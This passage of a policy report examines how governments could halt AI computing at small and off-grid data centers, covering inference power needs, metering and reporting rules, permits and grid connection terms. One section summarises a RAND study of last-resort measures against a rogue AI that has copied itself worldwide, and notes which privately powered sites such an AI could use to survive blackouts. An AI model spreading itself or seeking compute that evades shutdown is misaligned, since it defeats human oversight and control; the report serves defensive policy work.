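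1,000 GB ÷ 80 GB ≈ 12.5 chips

It also needs memory for the text it is working on. H100s normally come eight to a server, so two servers with 16 chips and 1,280 GB are a sensible minimum. At 1 to 1.5 kW per chip, one copy draws 16 to 24 kW. A 1 MW site could then run:

1,000 kW ÷ 24 kW ≈ 42 copies, or 1,000 kW ÷ 16 kW ≈ 62 copies

Each copy can work on many requests at once, so the site could run far more than 60 AI agents. The same site would need 16 to 24 years to repeat Grok 4's training with 2025 methods. Newer chips hardly change the number of copies per megawatt. They have more memory, so eight might be enough for one copy, but at 2.7 kW each they would still draw about 22 kW.

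The most capable closed models may be larger, but running even a 5 TB model would need only about 80 H100s and 80 to 120 kW, less than a thousandth of the power of a large training site.

Sixteen H100s is also the largest group of chips that Scher and colleagues' treaty would leave unmonitored. Barnett, who works at the same institute, thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster. Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could, with or without modification, do catastrophic harm itself or substantially help to develop a model that could. If such a model already existed, governments would have to find and monitor much smaller clusters than the treaty covers. Barnett considers this so difficult that the priority should be to prevent anyone from training such a model.

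Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem either. Training normally leaves copies on many chips and in many checkpoints, and no government can prove to another that it has deleted them all. The best open-weight models are also only months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model turned out to be dangerous and other developers kept releasing open-weight models, a government might have less than a year before people could download a similar one.

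Small sites limit how much computing an AI system can do. Many current models give better answers when they can compute for longer, and Barnett notes that if danger depends on a large amount of this computing, the danger may be confined to large clusters. An AI system that helps one person plan an attack might need only a single copy, but thousands of copies doing AI research would need many megawatts, plus more chips for experiments. Limiting large sites would therefore reduce the amount of dangerous work, even if it couldn't stop all of it.

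### A farm in California and a power plant in Alaska

benbyfax's *We built a solar data center on a farm* describes a small project in which volunteers ran an AI chip away from the main grid. They borrowed most of the parts and assembled them in a field in California. They put one Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers, in a tent meant for growing plants, along with batteries, fans and silica gel to keep it dry. They had 20 solar panels but needed only six most of the time. They connected the computer to the internet through Starlink's satellite service and offered other people free use of it.

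The equipment gave off about 700 watts of heat and ran day and night. The group hosted Llama and DeepSeek models, but the card has only 24 GB of memory, so these were almost certainly small versions. A copy of a leading open-weight model needs about 40 times as much memory and 23 to 34 times as much power. Powering it would take roughly 350 to 550 panels of 400 watts each, at the ratio of panels to load in Newkirk and colleagues' design. A small company could easily afford that many panels, but they wouldn't fit on the roof of a house.

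The project in Cordova, a remote Alaskan city of 2,600 people, is closer to that size. *In Alaska, a Data Center Inside a Power Plant, Inside a Microgrid* (O'Neil, 2026) reports that the company Greensparc installed 170 kW of computing inside the Humpback Creek hydroelectric plant, several miles north of town. Meltwater helped cool the servers, which stood about 20 feet from the generators. At 16 to 24 kW per copy, the site could run 7 to 10 copies of a leading open-weight model, if it had suitable chips.

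Between 20 and 25 percent of Cordova's hydropower goes unused each year, and the data center could use that surplus. Its power needn't pass through the town's lines, so an outsider watching only those lines might not notice the data center.

Cordova's electric cooperative is a public utility, though a very small one. It owns the plant, invited the data center in and can switch it off. An authority that wanted to stop the farm would have had to find the tent, because the farm had no utility.

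### An AI that has already spread

If an AI system had copied itself to computers around the world, the authorities would have to deal with all these small sites at once. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three last-resort measures against a system that threatened humanity or the survival of the US government. Vermeer chose measures that the United States might be able to take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect, and concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

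The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A strong pulse from one explosion covers only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Data centers may also survive, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. People would also lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI.

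Shutting down the internet would be hard because no one can switch it off from a single place. It has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables. The United States might be able to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since American organizations run most of its central servers. But other computers store copies of the addresses, and a capable AI could use the numbers directly. Even a successful shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating, and people would still have to remove it from each computer without using the internet.

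The third measure is to release other software against the AI, either to use up the computing power it needs or to find and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work, because the defenders could give their software whole data centers to run on. But nobody has built such software, and a program capable enough to stop the AI might itself escape control.

Vermeer left local power cuts out of the assessment because they don't have worldwide reach. But where the authorities can identify specific targets, Vermeer expects cutting power to a group of data centers or a region to be better than a nuclear pulse. Private generation weakens this option most. A regional blackout would cut off homes and businesses while any data center with its own gas plant kept running.

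Private power might also help a site survive the pulse. Vermeer expects the pulse to damage electricity networks more reliably than computers inside buildings, partly because long wires pick up more of its energy. A compact gas plant beside a data hall doesn't need those networks, though it might lose its gas supply if the pulse disabled the pipeline's equipment. A solar farm could be more vulnerable than a gas plant because it has long cables of its own.

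The sites where this would matter most are already known. American data centers with their own gas generators have enough power for roughly 2.6 to 3.9 million H100-equivalents, which could run 160,000 to 240,000 copies of a leading open-weight model at 16 chips per copy. If an AI needed computing power that would survive a regional blackout, it could get far more from these sites than from any number of farms. Each site has an operator, an address and switches that people could open by hand, so an authority that had prepared could shut them down one by one. Vermeer likewise concludes that planning and coordination before a crisis would provide better options than any measure a government could improvise alone.

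### What private power adds at each size

The owner of a 20 kW cluster seldom needs private power, because an ordinary commercial connection can supply that much without the long wait that large developers face. The cluster's small size already makes it hard to find. Leaving the grid would also protect it from a search of electricity records and from a regional power cut, but would require a field of solar panels or a noisy generator.

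| Activity | Approximate power | What size alone means for a halt | What private power adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model on one campus | 100 MW or more | The site is hard to hide | It can keep running after the utility cuts it off |
| Training across 23 large sites | 300–800 MW each | The sites are hard to hide, but there are more to stop | Each site has to be stopped separately, without the utility |
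| A decentralized run like Covenant-72B | About 22 kW each, 430 kW in total | Satellites can't pick out the sites | No electricity records, and protection from a regional power cut |
| Running about 50 copies of a leading open-weight model | 1 MW | Satellites probably can't identify the site | The same |
| Running one copy | 16–24 kW | The site looks like any small business | The same, but the panels or generator may attract attention |

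Private power probably makes the most difference to a search for sites of about 1 to 10 MW, which utility records reveal more reliably than satellites do. A site of this size using H100s could run 40 to 600 copies of a leading open-weight model. Even at 1 MW, such a site could reach the draft treaty's training limit in 12 to 18 days.

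## Metering and reporting rules for large off-grid loads

When a site leaves the grid, authorities lose the utility's record of its account, address and meter readings. A law could replace that record by requiring the owner to install meters and report the readings, wherever the electricity comes from.

Several governments already collect electricity data from data centers, but none of the rules below would give an authority what it needs to halt an off-grid site. A better rule would require sealed meters on the cables into the computing halls, and could apply from about 1 MW at most data centers and about 100 kW at islanded ones. This would mainly help with a moratorium on declared sites. Owners of secret sites wouldn't report them, but reports from everyone else would make those sites easier to identify.

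### What existing rules collect

The European Union's reporting scheme already covers off-grid sites because its threshold is based on computing equipment, regardless of who supplies the power. Owners or operators of data centers with 500 kW or more of this equipment must report every year to an EU database on their energy use, water use, waste heat and any services they provide to the grid. But the scheme exempts sites used only for defence or civil protection, which is a serious gap if governments are trying to check on each other. Annual reporting is also slow, given that a 500 kW site full of H100s could reach the draft treaty's training limit in three to five weeks.

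The United States doesn't yet have comparable figures. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates national use with a model based largely on equipment shipments. The EIA, the government's energy statistics agency, has been trying for years to collect better data. It ran a trial with 50 data center buildings, described in *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (EIA, 2021), and concluded that it needed a good list of sites and the industry's cooperation.

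In March 2026, EIA launched voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC area, where it had identified 196 companies (EIA, 2026). EIA's administrator told senators in a letter that the questions cover on-site generation. The agency wants to follow the pilots with a mandatory national survey.

On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a survey, Form EIA-872, of every data center designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The size threshold doesn't exclude off-grid sites. EIA expects about 1,400 respondents a year. Comments close on 26 January 2027, and EIA plans to run the survey later that year. The notice doesn't list the questions or specify whether companies would have to answer.

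Even a complete survey would be of little use in enforcing a halt. EIA would collect the answers under a 2018 confidentiality law and publish only totals. That law bars officials from using a company's answers for regulation or law enforcement, so an authority couldn't use them to find a site and send an inspector.

EIA also collects data on power plants and their fuel through Forms 860 and 923, which *A Holistic Framework for Measuring and Reporting AI's Impacts* (Kneese and Strubell, 2025) lists among existing federal reporting routes. The long-standing instructions for these forms exclude plants that can't exchange power with the grid, so they wouldn't cover a permanently islanded gas plant. Form 860S, an inventory of state air permits for generators, may be more useful for finding one, because gas plants normally need these permits whether or not they connect to the grid. EIA sought a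 three-year extension of Form 860S in March 2026 (EIA, 2026).

The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced in Congress in October, would go further than the survey. It would require EIA to publish information on existing and proposed data centers, including their owners and energy use, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power* (Edwards, 2026). Fines for missing or misleading reports could reach $1 million a day. A 100 MW site could earn about $4 million a day by renting out its chips, so its owner could afford to pay the fine instead of reporting.

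Grid regulators have moved faster. In July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to file mandatory standards for large computing loads (Patel, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). In August, NERC raised the proposed registration thresholds to 50 MW and split registration between owners and operators (Ampyx Cyber, *NERC Computational Load Registration*, 2026). The standards would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100,000 volts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC and the grid operator PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

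In July, PJM proposed registering large electricity users and cutting their power during shortages, according to Aton's *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (2026). 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, states that FERC has since approved a requirement for utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more. These rules apply only to users connected to the grid. Vantage's off-grid site in Virginia, with 96 MW of computing equipment, would be large enough to register but wouldn't have to until it connected.

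### Hydro-Québec's rules for miners

Hydro-Québec's rules for cryptocurrency miners, which apply from 50 kW, come closest to regulating what a customer's computers do. A miner has to apply for a connection for mining, and the utility can refuse an incomplete or incorrect application. A customer that declared another use becomes liable for different connection costs if Hydro-Québec discovers the mining within five years of connection.

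A 50 kW site could run only about 33 to 50 H100s. Under the rules, a utility can attach legal consequences to a customer's declared use even at this size, which is far below the sizes in American grid rules. But the penalty is only financial, and it depends on discovering the misdeclaration in time.

The power cuts, to 5 percent of recent peak on two hours' notice, would be harder to adapt to AI. They are limited to 300 hours (12.5 days) a year, which is enough for winter peaks but not for a moratorium. A 100 MW AI site cut to 5 percent would still have 5 MW, enough to run around 200 to 300 copies of a leading open-weight model. A site with generators could obey the order and keep all its chips running.

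The scheme remains in force, but only as terms for Hydro-Québec's customers, so a site that buys no electricity from the utility does not have to declare anything to it.

### What a meter should record

Metering the cables that feed the computing halls is safer than metering each generator, because those cables carry all the power for the chips, whether it comes from turbines, batteries or diesel units. Vantage's site has 59 generators, counting backup units, and an owner could bring in another by truck.

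Meters on the generators and batteries would still be useful as a check. Over any period, the two sides of this sum should match:

generation + grid supply + battery output = computing + cooling + battery charging + losses

If the halls use more power than the known sources supply, the site has an unmetered source. If the sources supply more than the known equipment uses, some of the power is going to undeclared equipment.

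Readings every 15 minutes would be frequent enough for a moratorium, since they would show within the hour that a closed site had restarted. The owner should also report what a meter can't measure, such as the size of the fuel tanks, the energy the batteries hold and the backup generators on site.

An energy regulator could certify the meters and collect the readings, since it already has staff who understand both. The regulator would pass the readings to the authority responsible for AI when a site exceeded its declared load or restarted after a halt. In the United States, the regulator probably shouldn't be the Energy Information Administration (EIA), because companies answer its surveys on the understanding that the answers won't be used against them. State utility commissions would need new powers in places such as Ohio and Utah, where isolated loads are exempt from most of their oversight.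 Under a treaty, foreign inspectors would need direct access to sealed meters, because a cheating government could alter the readings it passed on.

### Checking the readings

A gas company's delivery records are the best independent check on a gas-fired site. A cubic foot of gas contains about 0.30 kWh of energy. Suppose a site with simple turbines, at 35 percent efficiency, receives 600 million cubic feet in a 30-day month (720 hours):

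600 million × 0.30 kWh × 0.35 ÷ 720 h ≈ 88 MW

If the owner reported an average of 60 MW, about 28 MW would be unaccounted for, enough to run 19,000 to 28,000 H100-equivalents. Fuel cells and combined-cycle plants get more electricity from the same amount of gas, so the calculation has to use the efficiency of the equipment on site.

Solar sites are harder to check this way. An inspector could calculate from the weather how much electricity the panels might have produced, but off-grid designs have many spare panels. The panels in the southern California design could produce about two and a half times the site's yearly consumption. The owner could add a lot of undeclared computing without exceeding what the panels could supply in good weather, so at solar sites the authority has to rely on the meters in the halls and on inspections.

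Inspectors can also check a site's reported power use against its heat output, which they can calculate there from the flow of the cooling water and how much the water warms up. Satellite estimates of heat are too rough for this, since a site could report 100 MW and use 130 MW undetected.

Chip counts provide another check on the meters. A site with 50,000 registered H100s should draw at most about 73 MW, assuming 1.45 kW per chip including cooling and other equipment. A reading of 100 MW would suggest unregistered chips or very inefficient cooling, and either would justify a visit. A reading well below 73 MW might mean that some chips were idle or that the owner had moved them elsewhere.

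### What power readings can't show

A large steady load isn't necessarily a data center running AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an EIA count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. Aluminum smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run day and night. The authority would have to rely on the owner's declaration, or on a visit, to know which kind of facility an islanded site was powering.

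Power readings also give only limited evidence of what the AI chips are doing. Large training runs can cause rapid swings in demand, like those at Colossus 1, because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. A fast meter between the batteries and the halls might detect these swings. A meter on the generators would record much less of them, and readings every 15 minutes would miss them. An owner could also try to hide a training run by having the chips do pointless calculations in the gaps.

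Meters are therefore well suited to checking a total shutdown, but not a ban on training alone.

### Choosing a threshold

Regulators could set the reporting threshold in megawatts or in chips. The table compares four megawatt thresholds. The counts for 100 kW and 10 MW are 2023 estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten use, and include all data centers, not only those for AI. The times assume H100s running at half their peak speed and the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

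| Threshold | Data centers covered worldwide | Largest site left out | Time for that site to reach the treaty's limit | AI computing missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | 10,000–30,000 | 70–100 H100s | 4–6 months | Probably around 1 percent |
| 1 MW | Several thousand, including about 1,400 in the US | 700–1,000 H100s | 12–18 days | Perhaps a few percent |
| 10 MW | 335–1,325 in 2023, probably more now | 7,000–10,000 H100s | 28–42 hours | Perhaps a tenth |
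| 100 MW | Probably a few hundred at most | 70,000–100,000 H100s | 3–4 hours | Perhaps half |

The 1 MW count is an inference. Koopmanschap and Barten place it only between about 1,325 and 30,000, but the bottom of that range is very unlikely because EIA expects 1,400 respondents in the United States alone. For the 100 MW count, Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026) cites a Harvard-led estimate that 403 American data centers use about 82 TWh (82 million MWh) a year. They average 23 MW each, so at most 93 of them could average 100 MW or more.

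The shares of AI computing are even rougher estimates. Epoch AI's database is a fair stand-in for a 100 MW threshold, because its sites average about 200 MW of capacity. It covers about half of the world's AI computing, and some of the rest must be at large sites that Epoch AI hasn't found. The estimates for the smaller thresholds start from the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's ownership data. A 10 MW site holds at most about 10,000 H100s, so a tenth of that total would fill around 200 such sites. About 200 full sites of 1 MW would hold 1 percent, and universities and medium-sized companies may well have that many sites between them.

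On these figures, 1 MW looks like the best general threshold. Lowering the threshold from 10 MW to 1 MW would cover the sites that satellites are likely to miss and add a few thousand reports. Lowering it further to 100 kW could multiply the number of reports several times but cover very little additional computing.

If the owner of an islanded site doesn't report it, the authority may not learn about it from anyone else. Even a reporting threshold of 100 kW for off-grid computing would produce few reports. Most would probably come from cryptocurrency miners who burn surplus gas at oil wells. Their locations are worth knowing because some could switch to AI.

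A threshold based on chips tracks the danger more closely than one based on power. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that set limits by computing speed. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10¹⁷ operations per second, and Anthony Aguirre above 10¹⁸. Depending on the number format, the first limit equals about 50 to 100 H100s and the second 500 to 1,000. At 1 to 1.5 kW per chip, the first group would draw roughly 50 to 150 kW and the second 0.5 to 1.5 MW, so a power threshold of 100 kW or 1 MW would currently cover much the same sites.

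A fixed power threshold will miss more computing as chips improve. If they improve as fast as Epoch AI assumes, regulators would have to lower the threshold by about a fifth every year to cover the same computing. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, a site with just under 1 MW of equipment could reach the treaty's limit in about five days instead of 12 to 18.

Officials can check a site's power capacity much more easily than its chip count. They can read a generator's capacity on its nameplate or in a permit before the first chip arrives, while chips are out of sight inside a building and easy to move. It therefore makes sense to require a report from any site that exceeds either a power limit or a chip limit, for example 1 MW or 500 H100-equivalents. The chip limit would catch efficient new hardware and chips in storage, and the power limit would catch owners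 who understate how many chips they have.

Owners could try to stay below a threshold by dividing a site into smaller ones. EIA's proposed survey would treat buildings on one campus that share power and cooling as a single facility, according to 商傳媒, and a metering rule could do the same. Such a rule wouldn't help with a decentralized run like Covenant-72B, whose participants were each below all four power thresholds.

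### Cost, secrecy, surveillance and evasion

Reporting would cost very little. EIA estimates that its survey would take 12,200 hours a year in total, at $94.94 an hour, or about $827 per respondent. By comparison, the H100s at a 1 MW site would cost $31 million to $45 million. Sealed meters and inspections would cost more than the survey, but a site that runs its own generators already has to measure its power to balance supply and demand.

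Companies have a stronger objection, that meter readings could reveal trade secrets. The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group, cites a Wired report that companies treat most details of their data centers' energy use as proprietary and usually don't publish them. Anyone can already estimate a large site's power from satellite images and permits, but detailed readings would reveal more, including when a company starts a big training run and how long it lasts. A regulator could reduce the risk by keeping those readings in the sealed meter and collecting only hourly averages unless an inspector has a reason to look.

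ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) argues that uncertainty about demand pushes grid operators into cautious, expensive planning. ARI wants Congress to make EIA set up mandatory, standardized reporting that breaks down each facility's consumption. Kneese and Strubell similarly conclude that voluntary reporting has not produced enough data. They also warn that state rules may drive data centers to states with fewer protections, which is a good argument for a national metering rule.

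The surveillance problem is much smaller than it was with Sacramento's lists of household customers. A threshold of 100 kW equals the average use of about 80 American homes, and the readings don't show what anybody typed into a model. The bigger danger is that a register of every large AI site, with its generators, fuel and batteries, would help a saboteur, or a president who wanted to punish a company. Regulators could keep the list of sites separate from the details of how to shut them down, and log everyone who looks at either. That would reduce the danger, but a government that ignored its own rules could still misuse the information.

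The hardest objection to answer is that the people who matter most in a halt won't report. A metering rule alone can't reveal a hidden site, and it would do almost nothing about 16 chips running on solar panels. But investigators could check any site they found against the list of declared ones. Gas companies and sellers of turbines and large batteries could also report their biggest off-grid customers, so the authority wouldn't depend entirely on owners' honesty.

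A reporting requirement would also make concealment an offence in itself. An authority that found an undeclared 5 MW site would only have to prove that the site was using 5 MW and that nobody had reported it, rather than that the owner was doing prohibited work inside, which power readings can't show.

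## Permits, connection terms and duties to shut down

Metering and reporting rules give authorities information about a site but don't make it easier to stop. Governments have more influence before the site opens, when its owner still needs permits and perhaps a grid connection.

An off-grid site needs several approvals, and a refusal in New Mexico has helped delay the gas supply of a 2.5 GW campus by months. But most of the officials who grant them have no authority to set conditions about AI, and permits are a poor way to stop a site that is already running. Grid connection terms are getting stricter, but they don't apply to off-grid sites, which gives owners another reason to leave the grid. A better rule would require every large AI site to have a tested on-site disconnect, whatever its power source.

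### Approvals an off-grid site still needs

In the four states that have largely exempted islanded sites from utility commission oversight, laws on siting, permitting and air quality may still apply, according to the Regulatory Assistance Project. The table lists the usual approvals for a gas-fired site in the United States, with an estimate of how far each could be used to impose a condition about AI.

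| Approval | Who usually decides | What the decision is about | Room for an AI condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use | City or county; a public landowner on public land | Location, noise, fuel storage | Some, as a term of a lease or development agreement |
| Air pollution | State environmental agency | Emissions from the generators | Very little |
| Gas pipeline | Federal or state regulator, and each landowner on the route | Need, safety, environmental effects | Little |
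| Water | State water office | Amount and source | Very little |
| Building, fire and electrical safety | Local inspectors | Danger to staff and fire crews | Enough for a disconnect, but not for limits on computing |

Agencies can usually impose only conditions that serve the law they enforce. An air agency can limit a turbine's running hours because they affect pollution. If it also required the owner to test AI models for dangerous abilities, a court would probably strike down that condition. Building inspectors could require a labeled disconnect switch because fire crews need one anyway. A public landowner has more freedom, since a lease is a contract that the company can decline.

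For a solar site with no backup generators, land use and building safety would be the main approvals left.

### Project Jupiter's missing pipeline

Project Jupiter, the OpenAI and Oracle campus in southern New Mexico, depends on a gas pipeline called Green Chile. The Texas company Energy Transfer plans to build 17 miles of pipe, 0.6 miles of which would cross state trust land. The land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission in March 2026 and again in July, citing greenhouse gas emissions and the strain on water supplies, according to the New Mexico State Land Office's *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request* (2026). The pipeline's planned opening then slipped from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026).

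The pipeline would carry up to 400 million cubic feet of gas a day. If Jupiter's fuel cells turn half of the energy in the gas into electricity, that is just enough for the whole campus:

400 million × 0.30 kWh × 0.5 ÷ 24 h = 2,500 MW

Oracle may be able to start Project Jupiter without a pipeline. *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reported that the company was considering road deliveries. *Oracle moves gas by trucks* (Stan, 2026) reported that Oracle already trucks compressed gas to AI data centers whose pipelines are late, at four times the hub price. A large trailer holds roughly 400,000 cubic feet, so the full campus would need about 1,000 deliveries a day. But a hundred a day would supply 250 MW, enough for 170,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents. If the pipeline were refused and the campus ran at a tenth of its planned size, it could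 therefore still be big enough to train a frontier model.

The federal government, by contrast, has backed the pipeline. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, used emergency procedures to shorten its environmental review from a year to 14 days, according to Kiowa County Press' *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for New Mexico data center*. The bureau's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline* describes a buried 24-inch pipe within a permanent strip 50 feet wide. Energy Transfer now plans to move parts of the route onto federal land to avoid the state land office, according to Wallstreetcn's *Oracle's "Stargate" Key AI Data Center Natural Gas Pipeline Rejected Twice* (2026).

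In October, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, objected that FERC's environmental assessment of the pipeline left out the emissions of the data center, the pipeline's only customer (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*). If FERC had to consider what the gas was for, it might one day attach conditions about the customer's activities to a pipeline approval. That looks unlikely, because the US Supreme Court held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) that agencies don't have to study the effects of separate projects, and Torrez's objection is in any case about pollution.

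Jupiter also needs air permits for its generators. These would let the campus run microgrids independently of the local grid, according to Oracle (Pitcock, 2026, *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico*). On 23 August the state supreme court paused the air permit hearing and an emergency permit for a well that the builders were using, according to Rep. Stansbury's office (2026). The court unanimously lifted the pause on the hearing 25 days later (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). It also restored the site's access to groundwater (Kinsey, 2026, *Water can flow again for construction of massive Project Jupiter data center*).

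The air permit then ran into a different problem when a local newspaper published emails in October showing that independent modeling predicted more pollution than the developers did, according to Heatmap's *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026). Oracle promised to try to cut the site's emissions by more than 30 percent. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reported that the state and the developers asked in November to delay the public hearing.

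The grounds for all these delays were water, emissions and procedure. A state that wanted to block a dangerous AI project this way would have to find an environmental reason, and a court could reject that reason as a pretext. The federal government could also approve a way around the state's refusal, as it may in this case.

### A site that didn't wait for its permit

Delays like Jupiter's matter only if the owner waits. In Vineland, New Jersey, DataOne is building a 300 MW data center for Nebius, a Dutch company that will supply computing to Microsoft. DataOne first applied for an air permit for 32 gas engines and six diesel generators. The state found deficiencies in the application, and DataOne withdrew it in May 2026, according to Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'*.

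Meanwhile, DataOne ran the site on portable gas generators without any permit. Judging by maintenance logs, the first ones started in October 2025, but state inspectors didn't notice them until 29 July 2026. Floodlight's thermal images, taken soon afterwards, showed at least 45 of the 62 running. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency, suspected that DataOne wouldn't stop until it was ordered to. When Floodlight published its findings, the state had not yet decided whether DataOne was complying with the rules. The $1.1 million fine that Hale reported came later, apparently at least nine months after the first generators started.

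DataOne now plans to use fuel cells from Bloom Energy. A Bloom vice president told a local hearing that the cells emit little enough to be exempt from New Jersey's air permits, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center makes case for on-site power generation during 6-hour hearing*. If so, DataOne no longer needs the approval it failed to get, and the public loses a record of the generators, which is one of the better ways to find an off-grid site. Representative Jeff Van Drew told New Jersey 101.5 that the project involves no federal permits either, so most remaining decisions are local.

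One of those decisions could make the site much harder to halt. Vineland's planning board approved a second phase whose plans include a 1.5-million-gallon tank of liquefied natural gas, in case something interrupts the pipeline supply, according to WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan*. A gallon of liquefied gas expands to about 80 cubic feet. At 50 percent efficiency, a full tank would run the site for:

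1.5 million × 80 × 0.30 kWh × 0.5 ÷ 300,000 kW = 60 hours

If a gas company closed its valve, the fuel cells could run for another two and a half days on stored fuel, whereas the gas left in a mile of pipe would last only a few minutes. Planning boards can limit fuel storage, but they have no reason to think about halting AI unless a law requires them to.

The city issued two stop-work orders. It alleged that DataOne had started work on the tank and the fuel cells before getting approval, according to WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center*. The orders applied to construction, so they didn't require the existing generators to stop.

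### Stricter terms on the grid

Texas Senate Bill 6, in force since June 2025, is the best-known attempt to make large electricity users easier to control. It applies to users with a demand of 75 MW or more. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Off-Grid Data Centers*, a report from a law firm that advises energy developers, sets out the main terms. Users must tell ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, about any separate backup generation that could serve at least half of their demand. In a grid emergency, ERCOT can require them to run that backup or cut their use. The law also requires procedures for curtailing large users during shortages severe enough that ordinary customers are losing power.

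Much depends on rules that state regulators have been writing through 2026. Haynes Strader of Skybox, a Texas developer, didn't expect the rules to be settled until around the end of the year.

The requirement to disclose backup power is probably the most useful part of the law for a halt, because a crew sent to stop a site needs to know what could restart it. ERCOT can also order a site to turn on its backup, but the chips would keep running, as they would under the federal emergency orders for PJM. ERCOT could make a site without backup cut its load, but only to protect the grid.

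FERC's new rules cover data centers that have their own power plants. In December 2025 and June 2026, it ordered PJM to offer new kinds of service to "co-located" loads, which are physically connected to a power plant that is connected to the grid. Sites with generators behind the meter can also use these services. Customers that limit how much they draw from the grid can reserve less service, or in some cases none.

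National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) explains how PJM must enforce the limits. Customers need control equipment that holds them to the agreed amount, because FERC thought penalties alone might not be enough. PJM and the transmission line owners must approve the equipment, and some kinds need a full backup. PJM wanted to end the new services for a customer after one failure to obey an order to cut back, but FERC chose to end them after the second failure.

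A law on halting AI could copy much of this, since it relies on tested equipment rather than a promise. But the equipment FERC requires controls how much power a site draws from the grid, not how much its computers use. A data center that has reserved 0 MW of grid power can run every chip on its own generators and still comply fully. An owner who dislikes the terms can also disconnect the generator from PJM and use it to power the data center off-grid.

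The new services aren't available yet. PJM proposed to start them in June 2029, and FERC urged it to consider an earlier date. Power Magazine had thought the full arrangement unlikely to be active before 2027. FERC has also told all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or change their rules for large loads. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site.

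### Why strict grid rules push builders off it

An off-grid site avoids all these terms. New Hampshire, Ohio, Oklahoma and Utah already exempt such sites from most state utility regulation, and Senator Cotton's DATA Act would exempt their suppliers from federal regulation. Maura Yates, who runs the electricity services company Mothership Energy, told the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke that the largest companies can afford to look for a process with "less regulatory intervention". The firm sees no sign that Senate Bill 6 will slow the growth of Texas data centers, but that growth could include more off-grid sites.

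Figures from earlier sections give a rough idea of how strict the terms would have to be to drive owners off the grid. Curcio put the full cost of on-site gas power at $114 per MWh, compared with $92 for the grid. For an H100 that uses 1 to 1.5 kW around the clock, private power would cost about $190 to $290 more a year. At a rental price of $2.40 an hour, losing 80 to 120 hours of computing would cost the same. If a grid operator actually stopped the chips for longer than that every year, the owner would save money by leaving the grid.

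If a safety audit delayed a grid connection by one month, the lost computing would be worth about $1,750 per H100, which equals the extra cost of using private gas for six to nine years. So a government that wants auditors to approve a site before it gets power should have them do the audit during construction.

If governments almost never used a power to halt AI, owners would lose little computing time. With a 1 percent chance each year of a month-long halt, the average loss would be about 7 hours of computing a year. On these figures, an owner would leave the grid to avoid the risk of a halt only if the yearly chance seemed higher than about 11 to 17 percent. Someone who shares Fisher's fear of a hostile president might think the chance is that high.

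The obvious remedy is to apply the same shutdown duty on and off the grid. Regulators will also get a second chance with many islanded sites, because most plan to connect later. The Regulatory Assistance Project wants regulators to have rules ready before then, mainly because a site designed without the grid in mind may lack protective equipment. Regulators could ask for a tested disconnect at the same time.

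### Local moratoria and federal AI bills

Local opposition affects both kinds of site. The Next Web reports that 500 US towns have blocked data centers. In November 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. In March 2025, the research group 10a Labs found that local opposition had already delayed $64 billion of American projects.

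A construction moratorium works regardless of how a data center gets its power. By contrast, Governor Abbott's pause in Texas covered only grid connections, so it made private generation more attractive. But a town's moratorium leaves existing chips running, and developers can build elsewhere. It may also push them toward remote land with few neighbors, and neighbors have been among the first to notice private power plants.

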